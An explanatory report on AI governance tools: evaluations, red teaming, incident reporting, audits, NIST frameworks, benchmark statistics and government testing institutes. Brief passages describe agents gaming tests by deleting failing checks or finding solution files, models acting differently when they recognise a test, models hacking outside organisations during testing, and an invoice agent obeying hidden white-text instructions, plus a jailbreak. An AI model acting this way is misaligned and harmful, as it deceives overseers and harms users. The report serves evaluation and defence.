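# Shared AI evaluation infrastructure, incident reporting and red-teaming norms as governance tools

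## Evaluation, incident reporting and red teaming as tools of AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and public institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it depends on knowing what an AI system can do and what it has already done. The few companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, hold most of this knowledge about them. Governments and researchers use four main tools to obtain it: evaluations, red teaming, incident reporting and audits.

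### The information gap

A company that trains a frontier model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, has access to the model's internal workings, training records, unpublished test results and logs of customer use. It may also have stronger models that nobody outside the company has used. A regulator sees only the product on sale and the documents the company chooses to release. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help people break them. But some of it protects the company from rivals, lawsuits or embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

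Developers also have blind spots, because a company that rents its model to thousands of businesses does not see most of what those businesses connect it to. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a risk framework from the US standards agency, describes the same problem across the industry, where whoever runs one stage of building or using an AI system often cannot see or control the others. The first person to notice a serious fault may be a customer who cannot tell whether it is a fluke.

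Tests before release produce evidence while the developer can still hold the model back, but they cover only the problems that evaluators thought to test for. Red teams deliberately attack the model to look for other problems. Incident reports record what went wrong in real use, which no laboratory reproduces well, but they arrive after the damage. Audits help outsiders judge how far they can believe the developer's own account, though they may reveal nothing new about the model.

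### One agent, six terms

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that reads a business's incoming invoices and pays them. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent can also act through other software. The firm's agent runs on a frontier model rented from a developer.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or will do if someone pressures it. For example, testers could give an invoice-paying agent 500 invoices, 50 of them forged, and count how many forgeries it pays. If they use the same invoices next year, they can compare the new version's score with this year's.

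Red teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or software, to make a system fail so that its defenders learn of its weaknesses before attackers do. A red team would go beyond the 500 invoices and try inputs such as a fake letter from the boss, a large bill split into twenty small ones, or an instruction in white text on a white page, which the model can read but the bookkeeper cannot see.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. If an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in white text and sends $40,000 to a fraudster, that is an incident because the agent contributed to the harm, even though the fraudster is mainly to blame. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The agent's readiness to obey hidden text is a hazard from the day it goes on sale, even if no thief has discovered it. A near miss is an event that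 almost became an incident. For example, the agent queues the $40,000 payment, but a bookkeeper happens to remember that the supplier closed last spring and cancels it. Only the bookkeeper's memory prevented the loss, so a record of incidents alone would miss much of what there is to learn. Laws and databases define these categories differently, which makes their counts hard to compare.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Suppose the developer says it tests every release for hidden instructions. An auditor asks for the logs, checks that they cover the version on sale, and looks for failures missing from the published summary. An outsider who only sends the agent forged invoices is doing an evaluation, because they are testing the agent rather than checking the developer's claims.

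In a system that works, each tool provides material for the next. The business that lost $40,000 reports the payment to an incident database and attaches the invoice. A test designer turns the invoice into 200 variants, with the hidden text in different places and languages, and the developer finds that its current model obeys 60 of them. Engineers reduce that number to two. A red team then tries to get around the fix, and within a week it succeeds by putting the instruction in a calendar invitation, which the new filter doesn't cover. That trick is added to the test set too. A year later, a standards committee writes two requirements based on what several companies have learned separately. An agent that can spend money must ask a person before it pays a new recipient, and its maker must publish its score on hidden-instruction tests. Auditors can then check whether companies meet these requirements.

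The weak point in this story is that it depends on the business reporting its loss. If the business had kept quiet out of embarrassment, every other customer would have remained exposed to the same $40,000 loss.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Much of the American vocabulary for this work comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the agency to produce a framework. NIST released the *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023, after several public drafts and workshops, according to the project's home page.

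NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST meant it for organizations of any size, in any sector, with any use of AI. It has four functions:

- Govern: set up the policies, responsibilities and habits on which everything else rests.
- Map: establish what the system is for, who will use it, and whom it could affect and how.
- Measure: test and track the risks that the mapping turned up.
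- Manage: decide what to do about those risks, and respond when something goes wrong.

For the invoice agent, mapping means writing down that it reads documents from strangers and can move money. Measuring means running the forged-invoice test. Managing could mean capping payments at $1,000 or deciding not to sell the agent. Governing means settling who in the firm has the authority to decide against selling it, and it applies to the other three functions.

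The functions have 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of a desirable outcome. A few describe the loop in the invoice story almost exactly. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that enable organizations to test, identify incidents and share information. Under Map 5.1, an organization estimates how likely and how large each impact is, and NIST lists public incident reports among the evidence for these estimates. Measure 1.3 calls for the involvement of people who did not build the system. Under Manage 4.3, organizations tell those affected about incidents and errors, and keep a documented process for recovering from them.

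The NIST framework, though, leaves companies so much discretion that two can follow it faithfully and still test their models to very different depths. The reviewers in Measure 1.3 can be independent assessors "and/or" the company's own experts, provided that those experts were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can satisfy the measure without any outside reviewers. Measure 2.6 requires that the remaining risk stay within the organization's risk tolerance, which the organization sets itself. None of the 72 subcategories names red teaming. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose among the categories according to their resources.

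That would be a serious criticism of a regulation, but it matters less for a shared language, which is closer to what NIST set out to write. Under Measure 1.1, organizations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, and outsiders such as auditors often find that list more useful than another table of good scores.

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through profiles. The best known covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST released it on July 26, 2024, to help organizations identify the risks specific to these systems and to propose actions to address them. On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

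The framework is now under revision, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category, Govern 3, has diversity, equity and inclusion in its heading. The instruction does not cover the testing and incident clauses. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The diagram with the announcement still shows govern, map, measure and manage, so the basic structure appears to have survived.

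### From "AI safety" to "super intelligence"

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The federal government has changed its terminology in this area more than once. NIST's center for testing advanced models began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and collaborative research. In May 2026 NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a separate group that helps develop guidelines and standards, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST attributed the change to the group's wider goals, which include AI innovation and adoption. Its six task groups nonetheless work on measurement and evaluation.

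On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means an intellect beyond the human, but Trump's order gives the term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, including spam filters (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order does not change statutes, and the lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. Federal agencies mix the two terms, sometimes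 on the same page, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Federal guidelines and state laws may therefore use different terms for the same systems.

The 2025 change affected the center's program as well as its name. NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still uses the 2025 wording that describes the center as industry's primary point of contact, and it sets out a program built around national security. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is charged with guarding American technology against what the page calls burdensome foreign regulation. That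 last duty makes it an unusual home for neutral measurement, but the measurement continues. The center's recent work, as listed by NIST, includes a draft guide to evaluating how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

While NIST's framework is advice to organizations on their own practices, the *International AI Safety Report* summarizes what researchers know about AI risks. It originated at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England, where the governments present called for a common evidence base on general-purpose AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

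Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and has final responsibility for its text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers on a team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. An advisory panel reviews the drafts. Its members were nominated by 29 nations, including China but not the United States, and by the UN, the OECD and the EU, with one member each (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the report. This gave the companies with the most private information a chance to correct mistakes but did not oblige them to disclose that information.

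The writers had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave only technical feedback. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and its stated purpose is to provide evidence for policymakers. This restraint is practical because governments that would never agree on a law can still put their nominees on a panel that reviews the facts, and some would presumably leave if the panel began telling them how to regulate.

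The second edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is responsible for such broader concerns.

Bengio and colleagues organize the report around the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. During 2025, the length of coding tasks that agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, and it has grown a great deal since. A careful two-year study of an agent's risks therefore describes an agent that nobody uses any more.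 Testing and incident reports cannot remove the dilemma, but they can shorten the wait for evidence, which is the best argument for spending public money on them.

The 2026 edition reports that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Inconclusive tests can still be useful. In 2025, several companies ran tests that could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Outsiders could not count on companies making that choice, because most risk management remained voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage such risks, and a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some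 practices into legal requirements.

The 2026 edition presents incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute that works on sustainable development. IISD lists it alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities and threat modeling, which means working out in advance how a system could do harm. IISD also writes that the report "recommends" layering several approaches, but this verb is somewhat too strong because the report makes no policy recommendations.

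The invoice agent illustrates the case for layered safeguards. Suppose a filter and a human check each miss one forged invoice in ten when tested separately. If they fail independently, one forgery in a hundred gets through both. But if the same forgeries tend to fool both, because both rely on the look of the letterhead, the figure could be close to one in ten, and the second layer adds cost but very little safety. A firm that only tests the layers separately cannot tell which is true.

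## Common test software, shared test sets and measurement rules

Careful laboratories often get different scores from the same model on the same test, so two of them might not agree on the results of the forged-invoice test. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the use of different test harnesses. A test harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result.

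### One evaluation, step by step

Inspect, a free harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the questions and correct answers, "solvers" handle everything between the question and the model's final answer, and a scorer marks that answer. In an example from the documentation, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model is asked where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry". One solver prompts the model to reason step by step, a second collects its answer, and a third prompts it to criticize and revise that answer. A language model then grades the result. If a laboratory leaves out the self-criticism step, its test has the same name, but its model has one less chance to catch a mistake.

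Two runs of the same test can use different questions without anyone noticing. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and compared the results with the official records. On a test about matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. Both followed the same procedure, but the data software had changed the order of the rows, so the procedure picked different questions.

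Agents' scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On CORE-Bench Hard, a difficult test for agents, Batzner and colleagues found that replacing one scaffold with another substantially raised one Claude Opus model's accuracy and lowered another's. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which covers a test of command-line work, therefore lists scores for each pairing of model and scaffold. Some scaffolds also adjust how much reasoning the model does, and the evaluator can't correct for this.

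Scores also depend on the computers and hosting services used to run a test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources. The setup with the most resources scored 6 percentage points higher than the one with the least, while only a few points often separate the top models on such leaderboards. The same model can also differ between hosts. One host may allow shorter inputs than another, or round the model's internal numbers more coarsely to save money. In one HELM test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, but a rerun produced real answers, a few of which were correct.

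Then the laboratory decides how many attempts to allow. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, every attempt is independent, and the laboratory runs five attempts per task. It could then report any of these figures:

- 60%, the average over all attempts
- 68%, the share of tasks on which most attempts succeed
- 99%, the share on which at least one attempt succeeds
- 8%, the share on which all five succeed

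The 99% figure, which evaluators call "pass@5", is useful for assessing the risk from hackers, who can retry until something works. The 8% figure is more informative for an agent that pays invoices unsupervised.

Many laboratories run each task only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Scores still varied considerably when they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

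Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, but many answers need judgment. If the correct answer is "$40,000", an exact-match scorer will reject "forty thousand dollars". A judge model would accept it, but might also accept a fluent wrong answer. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service test. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent's estimates of its own success looked better.

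A log lets others find such errors. The main international guide to running these tests is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to keep every input and output, the judge model's decisions, the exact model version and host, and all settings. The Princeton researchers found from full records of τ-bench runs that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which an overall accuracy score would not have shown.

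Evaluators can differ even in the last step, turning results into a published number. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. One common script averages the model's errors over tokens, the word fragments that models process, and another averages them over whole words. Batzner and colleagues report that identical predictions from Llama-2-7B score 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second. Papers often call either number "perplexity" without stating the method.

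### What a difference in scores can prove

Suppose a model completes 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 60%. The tasks are a sample of the similar tasks the laboratory could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 percentage points here.

Another model scores 66% on a different set of 200 tasks. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two models is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. The 6-point gap is only 1.25 times that standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this big about one time in five, so the result does not establish which model is better. For a 6-point gap to be significant at the usual 95% confidence level, the laboratories would need about 500 tasks for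 each model.

Now suppose both models attempt the same 200 tasks. On 180 of them, both succeed or both fail, so these tasks don't show which model is better. Of the other 20, the second model completes 16 and the first completes 4. The gap is still 12 tasks, or 6 points, but its standard error is now √(20 − 12²/200)/200, or about 2.2 points, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1% of the time. The best statistical argument for shared test sets is that 200 tasks yield a much clearer comparison when everyone uses the same ones.

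NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 120 of 200 tasks and always fails the other 80. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, but its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which running the same tasks again will not reduce. If the model instead has a 60% chance of solving each task, running every task five times reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points.

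These two models have the same average but need different treatment. An engineer can study the 80 tasks that the first model always fails, or forbid the agent to attempt them, but the second model could fail on any task. For this reason, the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models and found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, although accuracy rose steadily.

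NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. Applied to 22 frontier models on three common tests, the method gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required extra assumptions. It also showed that the difficulty labels on a set of graduate-level science questions had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. People who write a test may be poor judges of which tasks will be hard for an AI, so it is risky to base a safety threshold on their labels.

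These calculations don't detect a mistake that affects every task, such as too little memory or a bad prompt, so a large test can still give a precise but misleading score.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, for example through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. It matters most in tests of whether a model could do something dangerous. If a model fails a hacking task because of a clumsy prompt, the laboratory has learned little about what a skilled hacker could do with the model. A model may also refuse a task it can perform, so the international network asks evaluators to record whether they turned off its safeguards and what they did to get around refusals.

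This seems to conflict with fair comparison, since the best prompt for one model may work poorly for another. The network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each can do. If the aim is to compare the models under fixed conditions, the prompts should stay the same too. Finding out which model is better and how dangerous a model could be may therefore need separate runs.

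Elicitation can also go too far. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. The network calls failing to separate tuning from final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It suggests looking closely at two to five tasks first, then using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the setup and saving 20–30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, that could leave only 50 for the final test, where a 60% score would have a standard error of about 7 points. The network adds that the percentages are only a starting point and that the number of tasks matters more, so a small laboratory may do better to tune its prompts on a different public test and keep all 200 tasks for the final score.

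### Who maintains the shared tools

Inspect is the closest thing government testers have to common test software. The UK AISI develops it with public funding. The institute released it publicly in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Anyone may use or modify the code, which works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Socket's *inspect-ai* page lists over 200 ready-made evaluations. The international network recommends Inspect or Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, so that evaluators don't have to write everything themselves and introduce new bugs.

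AILuminate supplies the test questions as well as the software. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that help fund it. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, along with experts from Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Several of these companies sell the kind of model that the test grades, which gives them a reason both to accept the results and to prefer a test they can pass.

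AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in twelve categories of hazard. A combination of safety models grades the answers. Version 1.0 used only English. Each test was one question and one reply, so MLCommons left out hazards that develop over a longer conversation. The test would not show whether an agent pays forged invoices. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), several frontier models earned AILuminate ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but all the models tested did worse when the prompts were deliberate attacks. A buyer who sees only the rating for ordinary use could easily assume it also covers attacks.

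NIST, which the US government funds, mostly contributes written guidance. In January 2026 it released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing and running automated tests of language models and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is intended for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside testing organizations. The international network based its own guide on the draft and added more detail on elicitation for outside evaluators. Neither guide covers every kind of test. NIST's separate draft on how much AI helps people, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), has been open for comment since November 24, 2026.

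Every Eval Ever addresses the disorder in published results with a standard format and a public database that anyone can add to. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, launched the project in February 2026. The format has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. Converters turn logs from Inspect, HELM and another popular harness into this format.

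By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests, whose results had arrived in 31 formats. Evaluators often left out details of how they ran the tests. On average across those formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature setting and 27% named the service or platform that ran the model. When every record is counted equally, 98% did not name the platform. A common format makes these omissions visible, though it cannot recover the missing information.

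Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests, which are more expensive. Everyone benefits from the shared records, but no single organization gains enough to pay for them all, so the project depends largely on contributors. When two contributors report different scores for the same model and test, the maintainers keep both. They correct errors openly and keep the old record. This makes the database messier than a leaderboard but much more useful for explaining discrepancies.

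### How good tests go bad

Questions and answers from public tests spread across the internet, and developers may unintentionally train models on them, which evaluators call contamination. If a model that can do 60% of the tasks in a test has memorized 20 of the 200 answers, its expected score rises to 64%. This four-point increase is larger than one standard error, and repeating the test does not remove it. The international network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

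Tests also become saturated, meaning that every leading model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer shows which model is better. This can happen suddenly if the questions are all similarly difficult, because a modest improvement lets a model answer nearly all of them. Batzner and colleagues found that question difficulty varied much more in Wordle Arena, a word game test, than in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, so they expect the word game to stay useful for longer.

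Some tasks in shared test sets never worked properly. In 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench released version 4.0, which removed 8 of the previous version's 74 tasks and revised 20 more, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page. They dropped saturated tasks, repaired faulty ones and gave the agents more suitable amounts of time, processing power and memory. The maintainers report fewer timeouts and errors as a result. They deserve credit for these changes, but the fact that more than a third of a prominent test's tasks needed changing should make people cautious about tests that nobody maintains.

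A capable agent may also pass a test without doing the task. It might search for the answers online, delete a check that its code fails, or find a solution file that the evaluator forgot to remove. The international network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test computer, and using other models to search the logs for cheating. Isolation also protects people outside the test. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organizations during testing that summer.

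Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to fix. It may change how the model behaves. Suppose the invoice agent pays 20% of forgeries in normal work but none when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 30% of the test invoices, the laboratory measures a failure rate of 14%. If a later version recognizes 90%, the measured rate falls to 2%, so the agent looks seven times safer even though customers lose just as much money.

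Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects it is being tested. The network asks evaluators to report how often this happens and discuss how it affects the results. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how often that happens. The share of transcripts that mention a test is therefore a minimum for how often the model recognizes one. If a model's safety score improves while this share rises, the improvement deserves little trust until the laboratory has checked the model's behavior on more realistic tasks or in actual use.

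### Should there be one common suite?

A single official set of tests looks attractive because results can differ in so many ways. Taylor calls for public, standardized testing tools and safety benchmarks that people can interpret. According to his biography, he established NIST's center for AI testing and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. A common suite would allow the paired comparisons described above, and a small company could use it without hiring a team of test designers.

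If a government required a 95% score on a fixed set of forged invoices, developers would train their agents on invoices like those, and the agents could still be fooled by a forged calendar invitation. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST has discussed this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The companies need not be dishonest for this to happen, because an engineer with a deadline will naturally work on the failures that count in the official test.

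A single suite would also give everyone the same blind spots. According to MLCommons, for example, AILuminate doesn't work well in many African languages, because neither the chatbots nor the models that grade them cover those languages well enough. If every regulator relied on that test, a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in Hausa could pass everywhere. NIST does not seem to want a universal test. In August 2026 it released a draft framework, the TEVV-Athlon, to help organizations design their own tests, as an alternative to what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored tests fit their purpose better, but a regulator can't easily compare two companies that each wrote their own.

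One way to stop developers from training on test questions is to keep the questions secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, grades models on data that is not available elsewhere, starting with models that handle both images and text (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders cannot check secret questions for errors like those in τ-bench. And if a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question during the first test, so later tests no longer use questions it hasn't seen.

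Maintainers can also replace the tasks regularly, as Terminal-Bench does. This deals with saturation and limits the damage from leaks, but scores from different versions are no longer directly comparable. A model that scores 70% on this year's tasks may be more capable than one that scored 75% on last year's. To compare versions, maintainers can keep some old tasks in the new set or run older models on it, if the developers still offer those models.

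The most promising arrangement is to run many different test sets on common software and publish the results in a common format. A bank could test invoices and a hospital could test medical advice, while both kept the same kinds of logs and reported uncertainty in the same way. Regulators could add secret tasks of their own. This would remove many accidental differences between laboratories without giving developers a single test set to optimize for. Repeating important tests on different software would still be wise, because a bug in the common software would affect everybody's results. The discrepancy in LLaMA 65B's scores was discovered only because people had tested the model with more than one program.

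## Government testing institutes and joint testing

A government cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Several governments have set up institutes that negotiate for early access and run the tests. The two main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### From the agreement to the published result

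Testing before release starts with a voluntary agreement. UK AISI has such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. The American center, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), these build on earlier partnerships, which the center renegotiated to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or what it would expect a company to do after a bad result.

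The American agreements cover testing before and after release. Evaluators may work in classified settings, and developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to PixelMind AI (2026). Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and completes the other five. A criminal who found a way around the refusals might use it to complete 60. An institute therefore needs to measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

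Evaluators usually have little time to test a model, since the developer has a release date in mind. UK AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a hurried test may make a model look less capable than it is. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision the test will inform, and to begin with light tests that show where to test more thoroughly.

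The developer gets the findings and may strengthen its safeguards or delay the model. In Britain, the decision to release remains the company's.

The two institutes now differ most in what they publish. UK AISI has published results for several leading American models in 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, but the 2026 model assessments on NIST's list of CAISI publications all cover Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). CAISI was more open in late 2024, when the two institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

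ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American center had stopped publishing its research. The center has still issued guidance, including a draft later that month, but the public can't learn from guidance how any particular model performed.

### A British test of GPT-5.5

UK AISI published its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. One part used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that experts build for attack practice. This one imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks from start to finish. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and that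 the model seemed about as good at attacks as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, or slightly worse.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A company testing only its own models could not have established this. The finding also helps a government decide whether to restrict a model, because a restriction provides less time when a competitor has already reached the same level.

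OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public anyway, relying on safeguards that block worrying cyber requests from everyone except people it has vetted. Anthropic had kept its comparable model from the public. The two companies made opposite decisions on similar evidence, and the test could not show which of them was right.

### Kimi K3, tested by both institutes

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by July 27. Once weights are public, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline.

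The main test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches. CAISI (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

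The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the 32-step corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

Ten attempts is a small number. If two equally good models had seven successes between them, a split of six to one or wider would happen about 6% of the time. The 20 to 0 gap on the exploit tasks is much stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind.

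Evaluators had switched off safeguards on the American models but not on Kimi K3. This does not seem to have put Kimi K3 at a disadvantage, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The ranking does not show which model helps criminals most, because the American models are sold with their safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more out of Kimi K3, even though it is weaker.

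The institutes acknowledged that, because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only a selection of tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route through it. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can break into small, poorly defended systems if someone gives it a way in, but not how it would perform against a well-defended target such as a bank.

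### The American interventions of 2026

Testing in the United States was formally voluntary, but in 2026 the government also began to decide who could use a model. The White House first intervened over Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that officials had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them.

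Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, while trusted organizations continued to use Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon then reportedly found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that let Fable 5 search for weaknesses in software. On June 12 the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

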